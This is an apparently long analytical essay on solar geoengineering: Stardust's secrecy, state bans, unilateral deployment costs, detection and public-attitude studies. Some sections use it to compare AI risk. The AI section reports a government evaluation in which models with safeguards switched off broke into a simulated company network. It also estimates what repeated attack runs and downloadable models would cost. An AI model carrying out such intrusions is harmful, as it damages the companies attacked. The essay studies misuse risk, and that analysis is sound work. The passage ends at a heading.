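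All of this evidence comes from the company itself. SRM360 still lists the status of the experiments as undisclosed, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences says it is unclear whether any tests have happened. In April 2026, two months after Yedvab's statement to DW, Linz still believed the flights were due to begin that month. She works on the same technology and had reason to follow the company closely. By contrast, anyone can look up the status of ARIA's five experiments on its website.

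### The reasons for confidentiality

Yedvab's main reason for secrecy was patents. In many countries an inventor who publishes before applying loses the right to a patent, and without one a competitor could copy the particle. He also argued that the secrecy would be temporary, because patent applications describe the invention and are usually published within 18 months of filing. The need for investors' money was another reason, since he said philanthropy alone could not have paid for research on this scale.

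He also argues that the public doesn't need to trust Stardust, because the company will take part in deployment only if governments lead it. He compares the process to drug approval, in which regulators test what a company has developed. Yedvab says in Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* that he would prefer a coalition of countries including the United States. The company has not specified which governments would have to agree, or how many. A promise to wait for one willing government would do nothing to solve Weitzman's free-driver problem.

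The patent argument reasonably explains why the company kept the particle's composition secret, but not why it hid a lobbying contract or the date of a test flight. The company may also have kept the composition secret for longer than a patent required. In October 2025 it said it would wait to disclose it until it had intellectual property protection, yet in May 2026 it published the composition while still seeking patents. It could probably have published once it had filed its applications, though outsiders don't know when that was.

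Stardust kept the recipe for its silica particle secret for commercial reasons, and nobody has suggested that publishing it would be dangerous. Its troubles are therefore weak evidence against withholding a jailbreak prompt for safety. They are a stronger argument for disclosing the information around the prompt. Without helping an attacker, a laboratory can usually disclose that it ran a dangerous-capability test, who saw the results, and why it is withholding the details.

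### The particles and their reception

In May 2026 Stardust posted a set of research papers, most written with university scientists, and finally disclosed what its particles contain. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) describes spheres of amorphous silica, a common food additive, half a thousandth of a millimetre across. A second design has a core of calcium carbonate inside a silica shell. The company argues that these particles would react less than other minerals with the gases that control the ozone layer, and would avoid the drawbacks of sulphur.

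Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), a weekly newsletter, summarises the papers. In laboratory tests, amorphous silica took up much less hydrogen chloride, a gas involved in ozone loss, than calcite or alumina did. Another paper reports that a water-repellent coating helped the particles separate into the small sizes that reflect sunlight well. A third estimates that plants making 250,000 tonnes a year could be running within five years. According to Yedvab, a million tons would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C, cost roughly $10 billion, and need replacing every year.

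SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* collected the specific criticisms that outside scientists could now make. Ali Akherati of Reflective pointed out that the company had made its chemical measurements at room temperature, while the stratosphere is far colder. Particles released on a large scale would also collide with the sulphate already in the stratosphere, and sulphuric acid would condense on them, giving them a surface much like that of the sulphate particles they were meant to improve on. Keith liked the work on coatings but thought the dispersal method was still "a few orders of magnitude" short of practical use.

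Sandro Vattioni, who studies solid particles at ETH Zurich, thought Stardust had concentrated on the wrong problem. He sees reduced heating of the stratosphere as the main possible advantage of other materials over sulphuric acid, and surface chemistry as less important. In Stardust's own modelling, calcite caused far less heating than silica, the material in its more advanced design. Vattioni rated some of the papers highly but thought others showed gaps in basic stratospheric chemistry.

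Scientists normally test new ideas through exchanges like these, which the secrecy had delayed. Keith had already made Akherati's point about the acid in 2025, when he warned that background sulphuric acid could coat any particle, but he did not yet know what Stardust's particle was. Investors put in $60 million before most of the scientists best placed to advise them could examine the material.

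### Whether late disclosure repaired trust

Publishing the papers helped with the science. Keith said he would have called them "an important new set of studies" if they had been open academic work. Yvette Ramos and Filipe Duarte Santos of the University of Lisbon found the level of detail unusual for a field where patents are often central, and credited the company with notable transparency. Some scientists had been willing to work with Stardust before it revealed the particle. The University of Leeds' *Scientific advisory for Solar Radiation Modification* describes a modelling project that began in early 2026.

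The release did much less for trust in Stardust. Visioni wrote that "transparency is not about releasing PDFs when it suits you", and thought two years of hype had led to materials that other scientists had already studied. Talati told Hiar that a company can't define safety by its own standards and then certify that it meets them. *Reading the Signals*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, which Talati leads, welcomed having more information but compared the release to a product launch. One paper proposes a system for countries to coordinate their cooling, built around the kind of particle that Stardust could supply and a tagging method the company is patenting.

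The tagging method shows how hard it is to separate the company's research from its interests. Tagged particles would let monitors identify who had released them, which could be useful to everybody. In December 2026, Doron Kushnir, who co-wrote the coordination paper, argued publicly for engineered particles on such grounds in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*. The argument may well be correct, but if governments accepted it, they would have a reason to prefer Stardust's product to sulphur, which nobody can patent.

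SRM360 chose the commentators, several of whom had criticised Stardust for years, so their reactions are not a survey of the field. They do show which complaints remained after the disclosure. People asked who would check the company's claims, who had set its rules, and whether it would have published a bad result, but hardly anyone still asked what the particle was. Stardust can't settle the remaining questions by publishing more papers. Independent laboratories could check its claims by testing the particle, and the company says it will open its work to independent validation.

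### State bans and theories about the sky

While scientists argued about Stardust, American state legislators were trying to ban solar geoengineering altogether. According to Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase*, legislators had proposed bans in 34 states by late 2025, and Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida had passed them. In Florida, an offender can face prison and a fine of up to $100,000.

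Some of the support comes from people who believe in "chemtrails", the theory that the white lines behind aircraft are secretly sprayed chemicals. The lines are mostly ice, formed when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. Some politicians have also blamed floods and other disasters on solar geoengineering, though nobody has used it on a scale that could affect the weather.

The dates of the bans don't fit well with the idea that secretive researchers caused them. Tennessee's legislature gave its final approval on 1 April 2024, the day before the Alameda test began. Louisiana and Florida had passed their laws by the end of June 2025, months before reporters revealed Stardust's lobbying and earlier flights. The Alameda dispute may have won some votes in those two states. Legislators had also been able to point to Make Sunsets as a real example since 2022, but that company advertised its launches.

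The theories would probably have produced bans even if every researcher had been completely open. A university's notice about a salt sprayer will not reassure someone who thinks thousands of airliners are spraying chemicals. The damage from secrecy is easier to trace in Alameda's vote and in the scientists who no longer trust what Stardust says. The effects of the theories and of secrecy may become harder to separate, because a false story about secret spraying is harder to rebut once a newspaper has published photographs of a real company's undisclosed test flight, regardless of what the smoke contained.

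The bans probably restrain careful researchers more than careless ones. A university team that announces its site and applies for permits is easy to find, and its lawyers will not let it risk a felony charge. Someone launching a hard-to-spot weather balloon can drive to another state, and Make Sunsets had already moved its launches after one government banned them. Larger companies can move too, but Florida's law could eventually affect Stardust because the state is one of the most efficient places from which aircraft could spread particles.

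So far this is mostly a prediction. There is no well-documented case of a research team abandoning a planned test because of one of the three state laws, and a city council stopped the test in Alameda. The laws may still influence which projects scientists and funders consider, but that would be hard to detect. Just Security expects private companies to continue developing and testing the technology without federal rules, so companies may produce more of the evidence.

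A similar law for AI might ban testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. It would stop the laboratories that publish their evaluations but do little to stop people who test stolen or downloaded models in private. Legislators in either field could avoid this by exempting teams that meet an independent standard. Talati's group is developing such a standard for solar geoengineering with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation, and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society.

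## Who could act alone, and would anyone notice?

None of the groups that went ahead without wide consent came close to changing the climate. A country trying to cool the whole planet alone would need money, which is the easiest of its needs to meet, as well as a fleet of aircraft that nobody has built and enough power to carry on when others objected.

### What cooling would cost

Crutzen estimated the warming from cleaner air at 1.4 watts per square metre and the cost of offsetting it at $25 billion to $50 billion a year. Each million tonnes of sulphur in the stratosphere offsets 0.75 watts per square metre, so this would take about 1.9 million tonnes (1.4 divided by 0.75). Someone would have to add one to two million tonnes a year to maintain that amount. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* puts the cost at $25 billion per million tonnes. The world was then spending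 almost $1,000 billion a year on its armed forces.

Crutzen's unit price came from a 1992 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimated the cost of using naval guns and balloons. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, compared those methods with aircraft and rockets and asked manufacturers what their machines could do. They chose a purpose-built plane that would deliver sulphur dioxide for about $1,400 a tonne. Modernised guns would cost about 14 times as much and balloons about 28 times. A plane can also carry molten sulphur and burn it on board, which halves the weight it has to lift. A tonne of sulphur makes two tonnes of sulphur dioxide, so their price is $2,800 per tonne of sulphur, compared with Crutzen's $25,000.

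Smith and Wagner estimate an average cost of $2.25 billion a year over 15 years. This is far below Crutzen's 2006 estimate, but much of the difference comes from the smaller size of their programme. It would only halve the rate of warming, and by its fifteenth year it would have lowered the temperature by 0.3 °C. Crutzen's 1.4 watts per square metre is worth about 1.1 °C on their assumptions. They also assume that a tonne of sulphur cools the planet much less than Crutzen thought. On their figures, achieving his amount of cooling would take 5.6 million tonnes of sulphur and roughly $16 billion a year, which is a third to two thirds less than he estimated.

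Recent cost estimates for large programmes are similar. *Cooling the planet on credit*, ECGI's summary of a 2026 economics paper, gives perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion a year. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) estimate in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* that a large deployment would cost tens of billions of dollars.

| Estimate | Cooling | Delivery | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
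| Crutzen (2006) | About 1.1 °C | Balloons and guns | $25–50 billion |
| Smith and Wagner | 0.3 °C by year 15 | New aircraft | $2.25 billion on average |
| Smith and Wagner's figures applied to Crutzen's target | About 1.1 °C | New aircraft | About $16 billion |
| Horton and colleagues | 1 °C by 2050 | New aircraft | Tens of billions |

These prices cover putting material into the stratosphere but not monitoring what it does there. Smith and Wagner mention $3 billion a year as a rough proxy for monitoring, which would more than double the cost of their programme. Even so, the sums are small for a large economy.

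### The aircraft nobody has built

No existing plane can carry a heavy load to 20 km and stay there. In an influential 2012 study, McClellan and colleagues had thought that modified business jets could, but the manufacturers told Smith and Wagner that these jets cannot fly above about 16 km. By then, others had repeated the mistake. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported "high agreement" that modified aircraft would work, citing McClellan's study and two others that had relied largely on its analysis. Counting the three studies as independent evidence would have been a mistake, and the same kind of mistake weakens any poll of a small field.

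Smith and Wagner's plane would weigh about as much as a large single-aisle airliner, with roughly double the wing area and four engines instead of two. They estimate that developing it would take seven years and cost about $2.35 billion, though a rushed military programme could finish several years sooner at a higher cost. Including the first aircraft and other preparations, the total cost before the first flight would be about $3.6 billion. Around 50 countries had military budgets above $3 billion at the time, and Smith and Wagner concluded that "dozens of countries" had both the money and the expertise.

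Seven years later Smith co-wrote the paper that cut this number to ten. Horton and colleagues found that companies in the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil can design and build suitable airframes or engines. These companies rely so heavily on government customers that they would be very unlikely to develop such a plane against their government's wishes. This rules out a billionaire acting alone, who could pay for the fleet but would have no company to build it.

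A country acting alone also needs airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, because cooling only one hemisphere would shift tropical rainfall. This requirement narrows the list very little. Six of the ten countries already have access to suitable bases, India may be close enough to the equator to manage, and the other three could probably negotiate access.

The number drops from dozens to ten partly because Horton and colleagues consider a harder task. Their programme cools the planet by 1 °C by 2050, or about half a degree per decade, which is more than twice the current rate of warming. They don't think it would be sensible for anyone to attempt this. It would need from just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft, whereas Smith and Wagner's programme begins with eight. Smith and Wagner thought such a small order would suit makers of experimental planes better than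 Boeing or Airbus. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* adds that modified existing aircraft could carry out a programme over the Arctic and Antarctic, where particles don't have to go as high. So the list of ten applies to one very ambitious programme, and more countries could probably manage a small or polar one.

### Why only two could ignore everyone else

A country with the planes to run a programme might still have to stop if other countries could punish it severely enough. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition, because they are now so far ahead of everyone else. In 2023, after adjusting for price differences between countries, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion, the American economy $27 trillion, and India's, the third largest, about $13 trillion.

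India is their example of a capable country that would have to give way. Its drug industry relies on ingredients from China, which could stop supplying them with little harm to itself. Its armed forces depend on Russian equipment and spare parts, and Russia increasingly depends on China. If both superpowers objected to an Indian cooling programme, they could apply these and other pressures without using military force. Nobody can predict how a dispute between the two superpowers would end.

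The paper tests this argument on three Cold War disputes. When the superpowers agreed on terms for research in Antarctica, reluctant countries with territorial claims there accepted those terms. But the superpowers disagreed over a US Air Force plan to put a belt of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. In 1962 the Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt by launching needles in the opposite direction, and the Americans went ahead the next year anyway.

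The third dispute fits the argument less well than Horton and colleagues think. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but France and China refused to join. France announced a switch to underground tests only in 1974, and China stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980. Horton and colleagues count this as a success for the superpowers because both countries eventually gave in, apparently with some American technical help. But France held out for 11 years, and in that time a solar geoengineering programme would cool the planet by about half a degree at the rate they consider. Opponents would then also have a reason to hesitate before forcing the programme to stop, since stopping it suddenly would bring the warming back.

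The conclusion about great powers is therefore weaker than the one about private actors. A determined middle-sized power with its own aerospace industry might hold out for years, while individuals and companies lack the means to start. Harvard's Salata Institute similarly reported in November that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature (*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, 2026).

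A country that could act alone may still not want to. In SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, Horton points out that the benefits would be uncertain, take years to arrive, and go to everyone, while sanctions, diplomatic isolation or even military strikes would come quickly and fall on the country responsible. He criticizes the free-driver model for leaving out these penalties. He suggests that governments could strengthen the deterrent by agreeing on a joint response and announcing it in advance.

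Deterrence has a limit, though, because a country can benefit from threatening to act alone without ever doing so. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), the paper behind ECGI's summary, argues that a country suffering badly from heat might induce others to organise a joint programme before it acts by itself. Its neighbours might prefer a joint programme because they could influence it. A country too weak to win a confrontation could still get much of what it wanted this way. The authors expect the incentive to grow as the planet warms.

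### Seeing a secret programme

Smith and Wagner thought a government had no hope of avoiding the penalties by keeping its programme secret. In its first year, their programme would need about 4,000 flights by planes the size of airliners to cool the planet by only 0.02 °C. In its fifteenth year, it would need 60,000. Their plan uses four latitudes, from 30° north to 30° south, and no country spans that distance, so several governments would have to know. A country could fly everything from one island near the equator instead, but it would have to inject more sulphur for the same effect or fly much longer routes. Either option would require more aircraft or flights, which would make the programme easier to spot.

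In May 2026, Smith, Alberola and colleagues systematically examined whether a country with no part in a programme, and no access to military intelligence, could discover it before its own climate changed (*On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*). The country could look for the gas, because satellites that already monitor sulphur from individual sources on the ground would detect the plumes soon after release. It could also look for the planes. Either method would reveal a programme long before it was large enough to affect another country's climate.

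Detection may become more sensitive. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, simulated observations of a modelled atmosphere by CAIRT, a satellite that has been proposed but not launched. In these simulations, CAIRT could detect releases of a few tonnes to tens of tonnes of sulphur dioxide within hours to days. The first outdoor releases in Reflective's research plan are around that size.

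Smith and colleagues accept, however, that someone could easily run a small experiment in secret, as Stardust's undisclosed test flights suggest. Seeing a plume also doesn't show whether a government is telling the truth about how much it has released. Reflective wants researchers to model in advance what programmes of different sizes and locations would look like, so that inspectors could compare a country's reports with instrument observations. This would matter most if countries ever agreed on limits, because a country that cheated would then probably do so by releasing more than it declared.

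### Balloons and a very long hose

All of this assumes that aircraft remain the only practical method. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (2019), Reynolds and Wagner considered a programme with no fleet and no government, in which activists or other private groups each release small high-altitude balloons. It would be hard to stop because there would be no single operator to pressure. But it would take a very large number of balloons. MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare* reports their estimate that a hundred million balloons, each releasing about 10 kg of sulphur dioxide, would lower the temperature by around 0.1 °C in the following year, after which people would have to repeat the releases. By comparison, Make Sunsets had launched 213 balloons by February 2026. Reynolds and Wagner think the scenario unlikely,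 though they suggest that a smaller effort could serve as a protest.

Martin and Moore (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *A Planetary Cooling Hose*. They argue that a hose reaching the stratosphere would be so cheap that a very large number of groups could attempt geoengineering. They accept that almost none of those groups would try, but the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If each actor has an independent 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten actors and 87% with 200.

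They also describe how a programme could arise without any group taking full responsibility for it. One group could design and build a prototype, then hand it to universities or government agencies for testing. The builders would have a large effect at little cost and risk less retaliation, because they would never operate the hose. Companies with other uses for tethered balloons could develop some of the parts. Oil producers could eventually run hoses to offset the warming from their products.

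Smith and Wagner left hoses out of their 2018 price comparison because the technology was untested and too immature. The SPICE team cancelled its small trial of a hose. The low price is therefore an engineering estimate for a machine that doesn't exist. If the estimate turned out to be right, it would undermine the argument that only ten countries could act, because that argument assumes that acting requires an aerospace industry. It would weaken the argument about detection less. A hose needs no fleet of planes, but it would release sulphur from one fixed place, and satellites already look for such sources. It would also be an easy target for anyone who wanted to stop it.

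Splitting the work between an inventor and a user removes much of the protection that comes from holding one actor responsible. AI developers who release a model for anyone to download have already split the work this way.

### What it costs to repeat an AI result

The best recent measurement of a dangerous AI capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, succeeding in every run that finished. The institute had strengthened the network's defenses and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

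The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the testers had intended. A real company may notice an intruder and shut it out, and the test can't measure how often that would happen. OpenAI's ordinary customers also have to get past the safeguards. The $168 is therefore the price of one attempt on an undefended network by somebody who already has an unrestricted model of this quality.

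Even with those reservations, an AI run costs far less than geoengineering. A country that wants to cool the planet must spend about $3.6 billion before its first plane takes off, roughly 20 million times the cost of a run. Breaking into one company also harms fewer people, since it affects only that company and those who rely on it, while a cooling programme affects everyone. But an attacker can repeat an AI run against other targets. A thousand attempts at the same price would cost $168,000, which a small criminal group could afford. If only one in a hundred succeeded against defended networks, the group would still break into ten companies.

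The attacker needs no aerospace industry and little of the specialist knowledge that the task used to require, because the model supplies it. The model itself is still scarce. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of money and computing power, and the strongest public models come from only three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. At this stage AI looks rather like stratospheric injection, with a few capable actors, large budgets and buildings full of equipment that are hard to hide. The resemblance ends when a model can be downloaded, because anyone with the file and enough computing power to run it can use the capability.

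### How soon others catch up

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the strongest closed ones by some months. That delay is of limited use because so much can change in the time. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December two models were beating its hardest network every time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never beaten that network.

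If open-weight models stay only some months behind, one of them could plausibly match this result during 2027. That estimated lag is for general ability, and a model can be much further behind on cyberattacks than on most tasks. A developer whose model does match the result might also decide not to release it. But several developers will face that choice, and such a model becomes public if even one of them releases the weights.

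A published jailbreak spreads even faster, because its readers don't have to wait for models to become more capable. In geoengineering, a government that read Smith and Wagner's paper in 2018 and immediately began a standard development programme would have had its first aircraft in about 2025. Other governments could have used those seven years to discover the programme and respond.

### Who can see the use of a model

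Satellites let a country watch for someone else's cooling programme without asking permission. Nobody can monitor AI use in the same way. When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can examine requests and close suspicious accounts, but outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to report. If someone downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, even the developer can't see how it is used.

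The victim may notice an attack, but by then the harm may already have begun, and an intrusion doesn't reveal which model carried it out or who was using it. Horton's case that most countries would hold back depends on others knowing whom to punish. They can't cut off an attacker's exports or bomb its airbase if they don't know who it is.

Large data centres are easier to find than individual users, so governments have a better chance of watching who trains powerful models than who runs them. Watching training helps with future models, but not with copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

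### Two different fears

The serious risk is that a major power, or a group of countries led by one, goes ahead with solar geoengineering openly because it thinks it can withstand the objections. The fear that a rogue billionaire or a small country will secretly change the climate has little support. Other countries would probably have years of warning, but they would have difficulty agreeing on how to respond. France's long refusal to stop its nuclear tests shows how slowly international pressure can work. A cheap, reliable hose for delivering particles to the stratosphere would change this assessment more than any further fall in the price of aircraft.

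There is much better reason to fear many small actors in AI than in solar geoengineering. The cost of a run is already trivial, and the main barrier is access to a model, which may last only months for any given capability. Outsiders could easily miss misuse until somebody was hurt. The uncertainty is how much damage each actor could do to defended targets, which the institute's test did not measure.

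Geoengineering researchers who publish a cost estimate can expect governments to notice any programme that follows from it, but AI researchers who publish an attack method can't count on anyone noticing who uses it.

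## What studies of the public show about consultation and moral hazard

Researchers began holding public discussions of geoengineering in 2010, when few people had heard of it. Since then they have run workshops, surveys and experiments that test two beliefs behind the rules for research. Many scientists and funders expect people to accept a geoengineering experiment if someone consults them properly. Many also worry about moral hazard, and expect people to put less effort into cutting emissions once they hear that artificial cooling is possible.

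### The workshops on SPICE

*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Recruiters approached them in public places and invited them to discuss responses to climate change, without mentioning geoengineering. Each workshop lasted a day and a half. On the first day, participants learned about two ways of removing carbon dioxide and two ways of reflecting sunlight. They then went home and explained what they had learned to a friend or relative. On the second day, they heard about the planned balloon test, drew up a list of questions, and put them to an engineer from the project.

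Very few participants were comfortable with SAI, but almost all were willing to let the test go ahead. They thought SAI was unnatural and would only buy time, and they doubted that countries that couldn't agree on emissions would agree on SAI. They accepted the test as limited research, provided it was safe for people nearby and the team was completely open about it. They also wanted governments to start work on international rules, and funders to give ethics and governance as much weight as science. Pidgeon and colleagues call this "reluctant acceptance" and warn against treating it as support for geoengineering.

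Some of the participants' questions were as perceptive as the experts'. One asked why anyone would test a way of delivering particles before knowing whether the particles worked. David Keith also came to think the test addressed the wrong problem. Even before the dispute over the SPICE patent, several participants said without prompting that they distrusted commercial involvement.

The review panel used the workshops mainly to identify concerns, which it asked the team to consider when planning how to communicate with people near the site. The workshops were much less useful for predicting opposition to SPICE because the study, as Pidgeon and colleagues acknowledged, deliberately left out people who already campaigned on such subjects. The panel also wanted the views of interested groups, but the workshops were meant to cover only the general public.

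### Why other groups were more sceptical

Phil Macnaghten, who had chaired the SPICE panel in June 2011, helped run a different set of discussions that December. *Living the Global Social Experiment* (Macnaghten and Szerszynski, 2013) describes these discussions, which involved seven groups of eight people in Durham, Newcastle and London. The members of each group had something in common, such as being keen gardeners, mothers of young children, or engineers and managers. Each group talked for three hours, and the moderators introduced geoengineering only after 70 minutes. They invited no technical expert, because people tend to defer to one.

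Participants would accept solar geoengineering only if they could be confident of five things:

1. Climate science is a reliable guide to policy.
2. Research can foresee the side effects.
3. Research can show that the method works.
4. Effective rules would ensure that governments used it only against climate change.
5. Democratic politics could cope with it.

The longer the participants talked, the less plausible they found these conditions. Most who began as cautious supporters, including some of the engineers, became far more sceptical. The engineers thought that a hose 1 km long would show little about one 20 km long. A public sector worker who was used to trying things out on models asked, "Test it on the planet?" Some participants began to question even limited research.

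The two studies took place in the same country in the same year, so how the organisers presented the subject probably explains much of the difference in results. Pidgeon's groups considered one small test and could question someone who worked on it. The later groups also saw campaigners' objections and a history of attempts to control the weather, including for military purposes, and the moderators asked them to imagine living in a geoengineered world. Macnaghten and Szerszynski concede that critics may think this influenced the answers too much, but they consider the wider discussion more realistic. In one exchange, a mother worried that the experiment would happen in her lifetime, and the moderator suggested the phrase "we'll be living the experiment", which is close to the paper's title.

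Neither presentation is neutral, so a team seeking approval could choose Pidgeon's format and an opponent could choose Macnaghten's. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore prepare the materials.

In *Public perceptions of geoengineering research governance*, Bellamy (2017) compared majoritarian, consensual and individualistic styles of discussion. Participants cared most about whether an experiment seemed controllable. Its size and location predicted their concerns poorly, which is further evidence against exempting experiments from review just because they are small.

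### Agreement on openness but not on who decides

*Cooling a Warming Planet* (Kaplan, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest of these exercises, two day-long forums that 171 people attended in Phoenix and Boston in September 2018. Participants sat at 26 tables, and each group drew up a research plan by choosing what to study, who should pay, which rules should apply and who should make the decisions.

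Fewer than a fifth of the tables favoured research on SAI, because people preferred methods that seemed more natural. Openness was the most widely shared principle. Some valued it because it lets the public see what is happening, and others because it helps hold researchers to the rules. But a consultation can miss important problems. Only two tables chose a policy on intellectual property, although patents had already caused trouble for SPICE and would later do so for Stardust.

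The tables agreed much less about who should be in charge. An independent advisory committee was the most popular choice in both cities, but there was little agreement in Phoenix. Many people wrote that the public should have a say, while others thought the public would slow the research down or should stay out of it. Kaplan and colleagues also found a flaw in their materials, which gave a figure for one university's total research spending and may have led people to think that universities have more money of their own than they do.

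The support for openness is convincing because participants in Britain asked for it too. The preference for an advisory committee is weaker evidence because people chose from a short list late in a long day. At one table, people discussed governance more superficially than in the earlier sessions, partly because they were tired.

### Richer and poorer countries

Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from rich countries. The United States, Britain and Germany accounted for more than 60% of country appearances in research on public attitudes to climate intervention. Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries, with at least 1,000 in each, for *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies*. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about solar geoengineering, about planting trees and other ways of storing carbon in ecosystems,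 or about engineered carbon dioxide removal.

Support for solar geoengineering was higher in the Global South (roughly, the world's poorer countries) than in the Global North. Irvine's *Landmark study shows the Global South is more supportive of SRM geoengineering* reports that average support for SAI in the North was 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, barely above neutral. Asked what would be necessary before anyone used solar geoengineering, 61% of respondents in the South and 45% in the North chose national support and funding for research and development.

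People in the South were also more worried that solar geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions and that it would spread risks unfairly between rich and poor countries. They supported it despite these concerns, perhaps because climate change seemed more urgent to them. In the South, 53% had experienced a major natural disaster in the previous three years, compared with 33% in the North.

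Age may explain much of the gap. The average respondent was 37 in the South and 45 in the North, and when Baum and colleagues controlled for each country's average age, the difference between North and South was no longer statistically significant. This explanation fits an analysis of individuals in the same surveys, *Demographics shape public preferences for carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering interventions* (2024), in which support for the solar methods fell with age. But countries with younger populations also tend to be poorer and more exposed to climate damage, and 30 countries are too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

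Bans were among the least popular policies in both groups of countries. Irvine points out that the question was, if anything, slanted towards a ban, because it described the technologies as "deemed risky". The researchers who want an international non-use agreement therefore can't claim much public support from this survey.

Most respondents knew almost nothing about solar geoengineering, and Baum and colleagues warn that some answers may be "pseudo-opinions" that people would change after learning more. In the British focus groups, opinions changed considerably within three hours. Opinions may become more fixed once political parties take sides. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how messages presented the technology and found that party allegiance influenced opinions more than the presentation did.

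National averages also hide the views of the people whose objections have stopped experiments. A sample of 1,000 may include only a handful of people from a small Indigenous group, and nobody from the town where a test would take place. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences still considers research on the attitudes of Indigenous people and the young "notably lacking". A favourable national survey would not have persuaded the Saami Council to accept the Swedish flight or Alameda's councillors to let the spraying resume.

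### Experiments on moral hazard

Participants in many of these discussions thought that other people would use artificial cooling as an excuse not to cut emissions. Macnaghten's groups feared that a backup plan would gradually replace the main one. Several experiments have tested whether people make less effort to cut emissions when they learn about artificial cooling.

*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, 2016) reports the most direct test, which used real money. Each of 658 people in Germany received €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kg of carbon dioxide. Before deciding, participants read one of three texts.

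| Text | People | Average number of offsets bought | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 243 | 4.00 | 3.51–4.49 |
| Climate change and SAI | 211 | 4.59 | 4.06–5.13 |
| Climate change, with more on its future effects | 204 | 4.22 | 3.70–4.74 |

People who read about SAI bought slightly more offsets, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. After adjusting for education, attitudes and other factors, Merk reports a statistically significant increase of about 0.8 offsets. This figure is less reliable than it looks. The text could have influenced people's answers about some of the attitudes, such as whether they felt a duty to help cut emissions, because they answered after reading it. The analysis also leaves out nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished the experiment, most of them because they took less than 12 minutes. The simple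 averages are still good evidence against a large fall in purchases.

Merk suggests that people saw SAI as a threat and wanted to make it unnecessary. Of those who read about SAI, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about climate change and only 3% said it had made them less alarmed. However, people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets, and so did people who approved of laboratory research on SAI. Merk's explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

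In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021), Americans said how they would vote in a referendum on a national carbon tax. Those who had received information about solar geoengineering were significantly more likely to support the tax. The referendum was hypothetical, so supporting the tax cost them nothing.

A laboratory game added the problem that one person's decision can affect everyone. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) had 120 students play 15 rounds in groups of three. Each player had 100 units of play money per round, part of which the experimenters later converted into dollars. A player's investment in mitigation reduced the whole group's losses, so each player had a reason to leave the investing to others. From the sixth round, about half the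 students could also use a free but imperfect form of geoengineering after seeing how much their group had invested. Each player preferred a different amount of geoengineering, and the highest amount anyone chose applied to all three.

In the first five rounds, both sets of students invested about 48 units each. Over the next ten, average investment fell to 41.0 units among those with the geoengineering option and 32.6 among those without it. Cooperation usually declines in games like this, and the option slowed that decline. Some of the effect may have come from introducing a new rule partway through, which could have renewed players' interest.

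The players had good reason to keep investing in mitigation, because it reduced the need for geoengineering and so reduced the harm from a player who wanted too much of it. On average, groups used 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, and the player who preferred the most was usually responsible. Weitzman's free-driver model predicts this result. In a later experiment, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were, and found that having geoengineering available generally increased cooperation on mitigation.

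*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews and colleagues, 2022) describes another game, in which groups tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster and one player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering. Kline, one of the researchers, says in a summary, *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering* (2022), that they found no evidence that the availability of geoengineering reduced mitigation. But the policymakers were reluctant to use it because they expected the other players to make less effort.

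People therefore seem to expect more moral hazard in others than these experiments find. American officials may have done something similar in 2001, when fear of moral hazard counted against geoengineering in government discussions.

### Why governments may behave differently

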